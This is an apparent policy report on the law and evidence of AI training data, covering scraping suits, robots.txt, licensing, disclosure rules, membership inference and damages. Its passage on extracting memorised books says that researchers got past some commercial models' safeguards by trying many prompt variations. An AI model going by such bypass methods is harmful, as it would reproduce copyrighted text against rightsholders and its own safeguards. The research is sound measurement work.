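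Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back in March 2026. She thought Reddit's posts were probably the kind of material copyright covers, but found an extra element in every claim, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not...* (2026). The extra element in the contract claim was a restriction on commercial scraping that went beyond anything copyright provides. In the interference claim, it was the privacy Reddit promises its users, who expect a post they delete to disappear.

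Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that the order decided only where the case would be heard, and that its statements in Reddit's favour, such as that Anthropic is bound by the user agreement, rest on allegations Anthropic has not yet had to answer. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer agreed that the user agreement lets bots visit the site but not scrape it, while calling the contract itself "an allegation of a bargain". The dispute is now in San Francisco Superior Court, where Anthropic can probably still raise preemption as a defence.

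The decisions on X and Reddit conflict less than their results suggest. Judge Alsup was deciding whether X had a valid claim, while Judge Thompson was deciding whether a federal court had jurisdiction and had to resolve any doubt in Reddit's favour. The complaints also differed, since Reddit emphasised how Anthropic entered the site and what it owed users. On either judge's reasoning, a site is safer with terms about access, such as a limit on automated requests, than with a bare ban on copying. Access terms protect servers and accounts well, but they do little to control what a developer does with text it already has.

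### Robots.txt and technical barriers

A refusal in robots.txt can remove a developer's permission to copy in Europe, but it has much less legal force in the United States. Chang and He argue that robots.txt can form a contract, in which the site offers access on stated conditions and the crawler's operator accepts them by fetching pages. They acknowledge that other scholars disagree and that only litigation can settle the point. Their argument is strongest when there is proof that the crawler read the file. It is weaker against an operator that never checks the file, because that operator has a better claim not to have known the terms.

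Some publishers have relied instead on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), whose ban on bypassing technical barriers, unlike a contract, applies even to people who never agreed to it. The ban covers only a barrier that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and Mashable, argued that OpenAI broke the ban by ignoring robots.txt. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed the claim, comparing the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't prevent anyone from walking on the lawn. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, calls this the first such decision in AI copyright litigation. The judge also held that copyright law preempted the publisher's unjust enrichment claim.

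Barriers that actually stop a program fare better in court. Reddit sued SerpApi, which sells a tool for collecting search results, and Perplexity, an AI search company, over extracts from Reddit posts in Google's results. Google protects those pages with SearchGuard, a system designed to admit people and block bots. The defendants argued that a barrier cannot control access to something anyone may read. A New York court disagreed in July 2026, likening SearchGuard to a door that recognises the residents of a house, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). The court let most of the DMCA claims proceed but dismissed Reddit's claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition as preempted, although Judge Thompson had let similar claims continue in California four months earlier.

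A federal judge in California dismissed Google's own suit over the same barrier in July 2026. The judge held that Google could never succeed under the DMCA over results pages that contained no copyrighted material, as PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reports. For pages that did contain such material, Google had to show that the copyright owners had authorised the barrier, and a licence to display their work did not imply this. Google filed a new complaint that added terms from its licensing deals, but the judge dismissed it in November and gave Google until the end of that month to try again. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, stresses that the judge did not declare the scraping lawful.

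The DMCA bans bypassing a control on access but not one that only prevents copying, partly so that people can still make fair use of works they may lawfully view. Law360's *Ted Entertainment, Inc. et al v. Nvidia Corporation* describes Nvidia using this distinction against YouTube creators who say it took their videos for training. Udio, a music generator company, made the same argument against Sony, but a New York judge let Sony's claim continue in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026).

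These are all early rulings on whether a claim can proceed. If such claims succeed, they could matter more to developers than terms of service do, because they don't require an agreement. Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) describes such cases as part of an effort to put toll booths on the open web. A barrier against AI crawlers can also keep out archivists and researchers who can't afford licences. Such claims still wouldn't help the journal with its table of mutation rates, because the DMCA protects only copyrighted works.

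### Paid crawling and machine-readable licences

Robots.txt can only allow or refuse crawlers, so several groups have tried to build systems that also let websites set a price. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025 and launched a test of "pay per crawl". When a crawler requests a page, the server replies with a price and a code meaning "payment required". The crawler can repeat the request with an agreement to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money. The crawler's operator has to register and prove the crawler's identity cryptographically, so another crawler cannot pass as it just by using its name.

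Really Simple Licensing, which a group of publishers and technology companies launched in September 2025, lets a site publish its terms in a form software can read. A site might allow training in return for attribution, charge for each page a crawler fetches, or charge each time a model uses the page in an answer. Small sites can join a collective that negotiates for all of them, much as songwriters do for radio play. Publishing terms this way also makes it harder for a developer whose crawler has read them to claim it had no notice of them.

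The Internet Engineering Task Force, which published the current robots.txt specification, set up a working group on AI preferences in 2025. The group is trying to agree on a common vocabulary, so that a site can allow search but refuse training, and on a way to attach those preferences to pages. Participants have had trouble agreeing on the categories. Many sites want to refuse AI answers without disappearing from search, but search engines now produce AI answers. The group is standardising how a site expresses a preference, and courts will have to decide what legal force that preference has.

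Compliance with robots.txt is uneven. TollBit, a company that sells AI developers paid access to websites, reported that about 13 per cent of AI bot requests to its customers' sites ignored the file in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3 per cent at the end of 2024. TollBit benefits from alarm about this, and its count includes bots that fetch a page because a user asked about it, which some developers do not regard as crawling. But researchers at Duke University who monitored crawlers in 2025 also found uneven compliance, with bots obeying strict rules less often than mild ones and some AI search crawlers rarely checking the file. Payment systems therefore depend on blocking bots, because few companies will pay for pages they can take for free.

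### When AI developers rely on contract

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can be much cheaper than producing the same abilities from scratch. Some developers that train on other people's material restrict this use of their own outputs. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google have similar rules. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller versions, and some let others distil them too. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly permits distillation, while Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 allows it if the resulting model's name begins with "Llama".

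In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but it published no figures. It repeated the accusation in a memo to a congressional committee in February 2026. The same month, Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying Gemini's reasoning. Anthropic also named three Chinese developers that month and accused them of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

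| Developer accused by Anthropic | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

These figures come from the accuser and do not show how much the other models gained. The amount of data is small compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, but not compared with the amount used in post-training. If the average exchange were 2,000 tokens long, 13 million exchanges would contain 26 billion tokens, more than half of what Olmo 3 used in all of its post-training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain only 0.3 billion, though a small set of well-chosen answers can still teach a particular skill.

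Copyright is of little help to the accusers. American law requires a human author, and the Copyright Office considers that writing a prompt does not usually make someone the author of the answer. A typical answer from Claude or ChatGPT may therefore have no copyright owner. If it has one, the owner is probably the user, because OpenAI's terms assign any rights in the output to the user. A developer that did own its outputs would still face the fair use defence that AI companies have raised against authors, though the *Ross* ruling suggests that a direct competitor would struggle to rely on that defence.

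The remaining option is contract, which also has weaknesses. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that many of these terms may be unenforceable, partly because copyright law may preempt them. Judge Alsup's reasoning about X seems to support their argument, since he objected to a company using its terms to control material that copyright leaves free. The more broadly courts accept Anthropic's preemption argument against Reddit, the easier it becomes for a distiller to use the same argument against Anthropic.

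I think a developer's case against a distiller is still stronger than X's case against Bright Data, because the distiller opened an account and agreed not to build a competitor, which is more than a promise not to copy. But that promise does not bind someone who trains on a collection of Claude's answers found online. An American judgment is also hard to enforce against a company whose staff and assets are in China. The developers made the accusations above in announcements and a memo, not lawsuits, and they mostly respond by closing accounts and restricting who may open one. Those measures limit future access but cannot remove what another model has already learned.

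### Licences that carry safety conditions

The parties to a contract can agree on what a model may do, which makes contract law more flexible than copyright or privacy law. A publisher could license its virology journals on condition that the developer tests whether the finished model can help with biological weapons, keeps the model's parameters secure, or uses the articles only in a model for approved laboratories. Some access agreements for biological databases already restrict how the data may be used.

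Commercial licences now contain conditions, though few concern safety. HarperCollins reportedly limited how many consecutive words of its books Microsoft's model could reproduce. One of Google's content deals requires reasonable efforts to protect the material from outside access, according to Search Engine Journal. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, went further in 2023 with Dolma, a free collection of three trillion tokens. Users had to state their purpose, and the licence prohibited uses such as military surveillance and generating disinformation. The institute replaced that licence with an ordinary open data licence the following year.

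In most cases only the licensor can enforce a condition in a licence. A publisher that has been paid has little reason to spend money investigating a risk to the public, and may not want to lose the customer. The licence could give a public agency or an outside auditor the right to enforce the condition. If copyright covers the material, the licensor may also be able to sue for infringement when the developer breaks a condition, but American courts have generally required the condition to be linked to one of the copyright holder's rights, such as the right to copy. A condition on how the developer copies the material is more likely to meet that requirement than one on how it tests its chatbot. A developer that can lawfully get the same material without a licence does not have to accept any conditions.

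In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) propose making the licensor a public body to solve the problem of incentives. They observe that an individual who threatens to withhold data has almost no bargaining power, because a few documents make no noticeable difference to a model. A national data trust would bargain on everyone's behalf. It would scrape the web, hold that collection together with ratings and examples written by paid workers, and license both to commercial developers. Its trustees would answer to the public and report to the legislature.

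The trust could require audits and filters, or require a developer to offer its model only through a controlled service instead of releasing the parameters. It would also take a share of revenue to support artists, reference sites and people who lose work to automation. This share would grow as models replaced more human labour. In return, developers would promise to train only on the trust's data, and the trust would check that they did.

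The trust is the most direct proposal for using data law to steer what AI can do, because the same body would control access to data and set safety terms. It depends on developers being unable to get good data elsewhere. But they already hold their own copies of much of the web, Common Crawl is free, and they need no licence where training is fair use. A legislature would therefore have to make the trust compulsory or give it something developers lack, such as unpublished public records. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the trust needs strong political support and that model-generated data could weaken its position. The problem of model-generated data has grown since 2023, as nearly half the pretraining tokens of a model like K2-Horizon are now synthetic.

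### What training data sells for

The private market for licences is growing without such a trust. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, put the market at $2.5 billion. Companies rarely publish their licence terms, so most known prices come from press reports.

| Seller | Buyer | Year | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google | 2024 | about $60 million a year |
| News Corp | OpenAI | 2024 | more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits |
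| Wiley, an academic publisher | undisclosed | 2024 | $23 million for access to older books |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | 2024 | $5,000 a book for three years, shared equally with the author |
| The New York Times | Amazon | 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |

Buyers often pay for more than the right to train on the data. A news licence usually lets a chatbot display or summarise current articles, and Reddit supplies a feed of new posts that an old crawl cannot replace. Buyers also avoid a lawsuit. EFF thinks this is the main reason developers sign deals, and that the uses are probably fair use anyway. The prices therefore don't show how much a given archive improves a model.

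### Whether licensing entrenches the richest companies

EFF warns that the copyright cases will decide whether only companies "with deep pockets" can shape AI. Carrier and Slater (2025) make the argument in more detail in their Lawfare essay, *Worried About AI Monopoly?* Finding the owners of web text is expensive because there is no complete register and each commenter on a newspaper's site owns a separate copyright. Unlike a start-up, Google and Meta can afford this and already have broad rights to what people post on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Google has also scanned 40 million books.

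Carrier and Slater expect most of the money to go to large media companies. If Stability AI had paid its entire value of about $1 billion to the owners of the two billion images it trained on, they would have received a one-time payment of 50 cents per image. Carrier and Slater calculate that authors will generally get about $1,500 a book from Anthropic's settlement over pirated copies. The law professor Matthew Sag argues in *A handful of cherries does not make a sundae* that content licensing cannot solve AI's training-data problem.

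Rightsholders reply that licences make markets more open. They argue that free use of their work is a subsidy that mostly benefits the companies with the most chips, and that a start-up that pays for its data should not have to compete with a large company that takes it without paying. They can also point to collective licences, which could let a small developer buy access to thousands of catalogues on standard terms. Averages also understate what some creators would earn. The author's half of the HarperCollins price is $2,500 for three years, and the author keeps the right to refuse, which may matter more to a novelist than the fee.

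The critics are right about a rule requiring permission for all training data. Twenty deals the size of News Corp's would cost about $1 billion a year, which almost nobody but the largest developers could pay, and would still leave most of the web unlicensed. Their argument is weaker against a narrower duty to license books, music and news from owners who are easy to find. A company training a frontier general model already needs billions of dollars for computing power, so data fees are unlikely to be what keeps a start-up out. The fees matter more to universities and small companies building specialised models, for which a single archive can be the main expense.

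The design of the fee could reduce that burden. India's proposed royalty, for example, would be due only once a model earned money. If flat fees were instead negotiated deal by deal, the developers of the most capable models would be best able to keep training as before.

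## Finding out what a model was trained on

A publisher can't enforce an opt-out or a licence condition without evidence that a developer used its work, and a person can't ask for the deletion of a record they don't know exists. A lack of evidence has already been a problem for Like Company in its case against Google. A training set is hard to observe from outside because storing it doesn't take the buildings and electricity that large numbers of chips do. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that developers can store data on ordinary hard drives and move it in encrypted form.

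Developers have several reasons to disclose little. The choice of sources affects how good a model is, and a competitor that knew the sources could copy that choice cheaply. xAI has called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A detailed list would also help people who want to sue the developer. Some developers may not know what their training data contains, since many train on collections that someone else compiled.

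### Disclosure laws

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires more detail about some sources than others. Developers must name large public datasets, identify their crawlers and list the web domains that supplied the most scraped content. The list should cover the top 10 per cent of domains, or for smaller companies the top 5 per cent or top 1,000. Developers don't have to name their licensing partners, and must name private datasets from other suppliers only if these are already publicly known. They report the total size of the training data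 by choosing from three very broad ranges, and don't have to reveal what share came from each source.

Developers do not have to list individual works. The Commission reasons that the Act requires only a summary and that developers' trade secrets deserve protection. It recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular site. The AI Office checks whether developers have filled in the form properly, but it does not check whether they trained on a given book.

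Compliance was slow at first. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. By December, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, which runs the same project, had found 80 but believed that another 46 models still lacked one (*GPAI Training Transparency*). AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most developers that used Common Crawl didn't say which version, so a rightsholder cannot check which pages they had, because Common Crawl publishes a new crawl every month or two. AIAL says the AI Office is now investigating compliance with this duty.

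California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), it requires developers to post a "high-level summary", covering twelve topics, of the datasets behind any generative AI system available to Californians. The topics include who owns the datasets, how many data points they contain and whether they include copyrighted material. An illustrator might learn a dataset's name and when the developer collected it, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

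Anthropic's disclosure under this law describes "billions of tokens", although Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. It also says the data "may include" consumer information to the extent any is present, which would be true of any dataset. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston argues that the disclosure falls short of the law's minimum requirements, but thinks it may be the best among its peers.

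xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, as PPC Land (2026) reported. On appeal, California argues that it is regulating commercial speech, because the disclosures help consumers choose between models (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). xAI made its case to the Ninth Circuit on 18 November, and the court had not published a decision ten days later. A general summary gives away few secrets, which weakens xAI's argument but also makes the law less useful to rightsholders.

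Members of Congress have proposed stronger disclosure duties. Adam Schiff's Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, introduced in April 2024, would have made developers identify the copyrighted works in their training data to the Register of Copyrights at least 30 days before releasing a model. Since copyright arises automatically, this could cover almost every web page a person has written. The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch introduced later that year, would have developers respond to specific requests instead of listing every work. A copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had used their work could get a subpoena for the relevant records. If the developer refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work.

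### Two disclosures compared

European summaries vary widely in what they reveal. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers one of the most capable models of its time. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, published a summary for its small open model, SmolLM3.

| | GPT-6 Astra | SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | more than 10 trillion tokens | more than 10 trillion tokens |
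| Large public datasets named | Common Crawl, without a version | eight, with links |
| Sites the developer crawled | only kinds of site, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services | none |
| Licensed data | "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives | none |
| Users' data | from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs | none |
| Named models that generated data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | two Qwen3 models |
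| AIAL's grades for transparency and usefulness | C+ and D+ | B+ and B+ |

Both developers chose the same size range, although SmolLM3 has only three billion parameters and is far less capable. Hugging Face counts 11 trillion tokens, rather than the 8 trillion given earlier, because it includes later stages of pretraining.

Suppose the German publisher of the virology textbook wants to know whether either developer used its online chapters. It can download the datasets Hugging Face links to and search them for its web address or a distinctive sentence. A match would be strong but not conclusive evidence, since a developer may train on only part of a dataset.

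The publisher would learn much less from OpenAI. It could check Common Crawl's public index to see whether that archive had fetched its pages, but it could not tell whether OpenAI used those crawls or kept those pages after filtering. It could also block GPTBot in future. OpenAI dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded, so some of it presumably came from someone else's crawler.

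Hugging Face could be open more easily because SmolLM3 used only public datasets, so the company had no suppliers to protect and no use of users' conversations to explain. Companies that have paid the most for unusual data are likely to disclose the least to rightsholders.

### What lawsuits have uncovered

In American lawsuits, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. Discovery has revealed sources that developers did not disclose voluntarily. The Anthropic case showed that the company had downloaded books from the pirate collections Books3, LibGen and PiLiMi, and had hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world" for its scanning project. Johnston notes that Anthropic's California disclosure mentions none of these collections and appears to omit the scanned books. A separate notice from Anthropic lists "physical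 texts" among the things third-party datasets may contain, which gives readers little indication that the company took apart and scanned millions of books.

Unsealed emails in the suit against Meta showed employees discussing downloads from pirate libraries. One wrote that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right". The authors suing Meta said it had downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes this way. In the New York litigation, OpenAI disclosed that it had deleted two early book datasets in 2022. A judge later ordered it to hand over internal messages that may show why.

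Discovery depends partly on the developer's own account of its data. Meta told copyright plaintiffs in another case that it had trained on nine magazine issues spanning 17 years. The judge said that claim "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

Searching the data directly is slow. The New York Times and the Daily News had to examine OpenAI's training data on machines OpenAI provided. In November 2024, after the newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI engineers accidentally erased some of the newspapers' results. Courts also keep much of the material exchanged in a lawsuit confidential, and a settlement can end a case before the evidence comes out at trial.

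A claimant also needs some evidence before discovery starts, because a judge can dismiss a suit that rests on suspicion alone. European courts generally allow much narrower requests for documents. In December 2025, French senators proposed that courts presume a developer used a work if there are signs making this likely, unless the developer proves otherwise. This makes sense because the developer has the records, but courts would still have to decide what counts as a sign.

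### Membership inference

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training set. Pretraining on a document makes its tokens slightly more probable, so a model should predict a passage it was trained on better than a similar passage it was not. But some passages are easy to predict even without training on them. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) reports that such tests barely beat chance on models trained on the Pile, partly because these models were trained on most documents only about once.

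*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested OpenAI's models on 34 technical books from O'Reilly Media, which had no licensing deal with OpenAI. The publisher makes the opening of each chapter and all of chapters one and four free to read, and puts the rest behind a paywall.

The researchers split the books into 13,962 passages of roughly 120 words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three paraphrases of each, and the tested model had to pick the original from the four versions. It answered 24 times per passage, once for every possible order, so that a preference for answer A could not distort the result. The researchers then averaged the scores for each book.

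A high score alone proves little, because a good model can often recognise human prose. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, picked the original 78 per cent of the time even in books published after its training data ended, where guessing would give 25 per cent. The researchers therefore compared older books, which OpenAI could have used, with newer ones. They measured the difference with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen older book scores higher than a randomly chosen newer one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the test does no better than chance at separating the two groups, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

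| Model | Training data ends | Paywalled text (95% interval) | Free text (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.82 (0.60 to 0.96) | 0.64 (0.36 to 0.93) |
| GPT-4o Mini | October 2023 | 0.56 (0.28 to 0.83) | 0.55 (0.20 to 0.84) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | 0.54 (0.28 to 0.77) | 0.64 (0.39 to 0.86) |

The result for GPT-4o is based on 19 older books and only five newer ones. An AUROC of 0.82 means that the older book scored higher in about 78 of the 95 possible pairs of one older and one newer book. When the researchers shuffled the labels "older" and "newer" at random, only 1.4 per cent of the shuffles produced an AUROC that high. Removing any single book left the AUROC between 0.79 and 0.87, and using paraphrases from two other models did not weaken the pattern. Two of the five newer books had been partly available online before the cutoff, which probably made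 the test less sensitive.

The difference between paywalled and free text is less convincing, because it disappeared when the researchers compared passages on either side of the paywall within the same chapter. The GPT-4o Mini result is also hard to interpret, because the model has the same cutoff date as GPT-4o but showed almost no recognition. OpenAI may have trained it on different data, or a smaller model may memorize less.

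Rosenblat and colleagues call their findings preliminary. All the books they tested were in LibGen, but GPT-4o could also have picked up passages from quotations online or from users' prompts. Tim O'Reilly, one of the authors, runs the books' publisher, and his foundation paid for part of the work. The AUROC for single paywalled passages was only 0.64. The study makes it plausible that OpenAI trained on some of the paywalled books, but it doesn't show which ones.

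*Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data* (Zhang et al., 2024) argues more broadly that outsiders cannot know how often a test raises a false alarm, because they cannot obtain an otherwise identical model that had never seen the text. Comparison with newer books is an imperfect substitute, because they may differ from older ones in other ways. The tests may also become harder to run. The O'Reilly study used token probabilities that OpenAI supplied to customers at the time, and a developer can stop offering them. The O'Reilly researchers also expect their method to fail on individual passages once models can pick out human writing more than 96 per cent of the time.

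### Extracting memorised text

If a model reproduces a long passage, that is much stronger evidence that it was trained on the passage, because it is unlikely to produce the same text by chance. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) studied models whose parameters anyone can download. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, counting the passage as memorised if that probability was above one half. This test is demanding because the model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6 per cent on average.

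Most models had memorised little of most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel by this measure, compared with 0.13 per cent of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta. Popular books are widely copied and quoted on the web, so models are trained on their sentences repeatedly. This helps explain why the experts in Kadrey's case could extract so little.

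Commercial models are harder to test because companies filter their answers. Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four of them the start of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Two of the models continued the text only after the researchers got around their safeguards by trying many variations of the prompt. The researchers recovered text from the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word.

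| Model | Share recovered | Researchers bypassed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | no |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | no |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | yes |

The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they had memorised. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, but a model can refuse to reproduce text it has memorised. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and two other models, after being fine-tuned to expand plot summaries into prose, reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

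Extraction can show that a model learned a text and still retains it, which was enough for GEMA to win in Munich. It does not show which copy the developer used or how the developer obtained it. Failure to extract a text does not show that it was absent from the training data, because models cannot retain most of that data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters could therefore store about 32 gigabytes, far less than the tens of terabytes that 15 trillion tokens of text occupy. As a result, extraction works best for famous books and badly for an ordinary author's blog or a specialist paper on viruses.

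### Planted markers

A publisher can prepare for this problem by putting a canary token, a unique and meaningless string, into a document before releasing it. Hausenloy and colleagues propose such markers especially for dangerous data, so that producers can detect unauthorised use. For example, a virology journal could generate 1,000 random strings, hide one in its web pages and keep the other 999 secret. It could later measure the probability a model assigns to each string. If the published string has the highest probability, the chance of this happening by luck is one in 1,000. This answers the objection from Zhang and colleagues, because the secret strings show what probabilities the model assigns to markers that were not in its training data.

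The model still has to memorize the marker. Meeus and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted invented sentences in books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. They could not detect medium-length sentences repeated 100 times, but had some success with longer ones repeated 1,000 times (an AUROC of 0.75). A sentence repeated 1,000 times in a text is conspicuous, though, and developers routinely remove duplicates. Varying a few words in each repetition helps a marker survive exact deduplication, but not a filter for near-duplicates or meaningless text.

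Some markers are meant to help developers filter documents out of training data. The files of BIG-bench, a collection of test questions for language models, contain an identifying string for this purpose. OpenAI nevertheless reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had got into GPT-4's training data by mistake. A journal could mark dangerous papers in the same way, but this would depend on developers' cooperation. A developer that wanted the papers could delete the string, or remove it by having another model paraphrase the text, and still keep the information about viruses.

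### Republished and rewritten text

Even proof that a model was trained on a chapter of the virology textbook would not show whether the developer broke a rule, because the developer could have ignored the publisher's opt-out, scanned a printed copy or crawled a student's website that quoted the chapter. The developer's own records may not show which of these happened. When a developer finds the same chapter at five web addresses, it may keep one copy and delete the other four along with their addresses.

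Synthetic data make the origin even harder to trace. If a model rewrites the chapter and a developer trains a second model only on the new version, nothing in that training would make the second model favour the publisher's wording over a paraphrase, so the O'Reilly test would probably fail. Extraction would at most recover the rewritten text. Under the European template, developers are asked to name any model on the market that generated training data for them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI names three of its own models and says it also used specialised internal and third-party models, without naming them. To trace its chapter, the publisher would need to know what each of those models was trained on and what text it rewrote.

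AI companies have a better way to detect distillation, because they control how their models write. They can add a watermark, a slight statistical preference for certain words that readers do not notice. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander and colleagues (2024) found that they could detect training on watermarked answers with high confidence even when these made up only 5 per cent of the training text. Their conditions were favourable, since they had access to the parameters of the model trained on the answers. An author whose chapter reached a model through someone else's paraphrase has no such signal.

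## Damages, deletion and the destruction of models

By the time a publisher proves that a developer trained on its textbook unlawfully, the model usually exists and has paying customers. A court or regulator may order the developer to pay, to stop, or to delete the dataset or the model. Paying damages or deleting the dataset doesn't change the model's abilities.

| Legal basis | Money | Order to stop | Deletion of data | Deletion of a model |
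|---|---|---|---|---|
| American copyright law | actual losses and profits, or $750 to $150,000 per work | at the judge's discretion | yes, for infringing copies | possible in principle |
| American consumer protection law | limited | yes | yes | yes, in several cases involving small models |
| European privacy law | fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, plus compensation | yes | yes | yes, if proportionate |
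| Contract law | proven losses, or a sum fixed in the contract | sometimes | mainly if the contract provides for it | mainly if the contract provides for it |

### Statutory damages

An American copyright owner can claim its actual losses and the infringer's profits. It can instead choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the owner proves wilful infringement, according to the U.S. Code's *Section 504*.

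To qualify, the owner must generally have registered the work with the Copyright Office before the infringement began, or within three months of publication. Few bloggers or foreign publishers do this. The German publisher of the virology textbook would probably have to prove its actual loss, which might be no more than the price of a licence.

According to the official notes to the statute, available from GovInfo, the number of infringing acts in a case does not increase the number of awards. A developer that trained five models on the same novel would therefore owe only one award. The amount also does not depend directly on what the models can do.

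### Counting 10.8 million works

If OpenAI loses its fair use defence against the news publishers, and the court counts all 10.8 million works they assert, the minimum award would be $8.1 billion and the maximum, for wilful infringement, would be $1.62 trillion. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) demands "billions of dollars". Nine regional newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft for damages that could exceed $10 billion, according to The Decoder's *Copyright pressure mounts as OpenAI battles over newspapers and pirate libraries*.

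The number of works that count may be much smaller. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found only 6.3 million of the works in its training data, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. That figure alone would reduce the minimum to $4.7 billion.

Damages would fall by more if the court counted newspaper issues instead of articles. The statute treats all parts of a compilation as one work, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Collective Works* applies this rule to newspapers and other works that gather separate contributions. The Times alone asserts 6,030,928 articles published between 1928 and 2024, for which the minimum would be $4.5 billion. A daily newspaper prints about 35,400 issues in 97 years, so the minimum would be about $27 million if each issue counted once.

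Earlier rulings offer some support to both sides. The appeals court in New York held in 2006 that an infringer who compiles other people's works does not turn them into a single work (opinion on FindLaw), so OpenAI can't argue that its training set is one work. But in 2010, in a case discussed by IP in Brief, the same court counted each music album as one work because the owners had issued its songs together. The court later allowed separate awards for songs that the owners had also sold individually. The Ninth Circuit, on the west coast, counted 2,700 property photographs separately in *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2023), partly because their owner licensed them one by one.

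The Times now publishes each article on its own web page, which favours counting damages by article. But two-thirds of the works it is suing over date from before 1981, when readers could get them only in a printed issue. A court could plausibly treat the two groups differently. The publishers have asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule that damages be counted per article. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he accepted 56 outside briefs on 6 November but had not yet ruled on fair use.

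### The Anthropic settlement

In the authors' case against Anthropic, the settlement covers 482,460 works, although Anthropic had downloaded about seven million pirated files. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or an Amazon equivalent. Its owner also had to have registered it within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. According to The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live*, a blog's summary of the official explanation, about three million files were duplicates and 2.5 million were in languages other than English.

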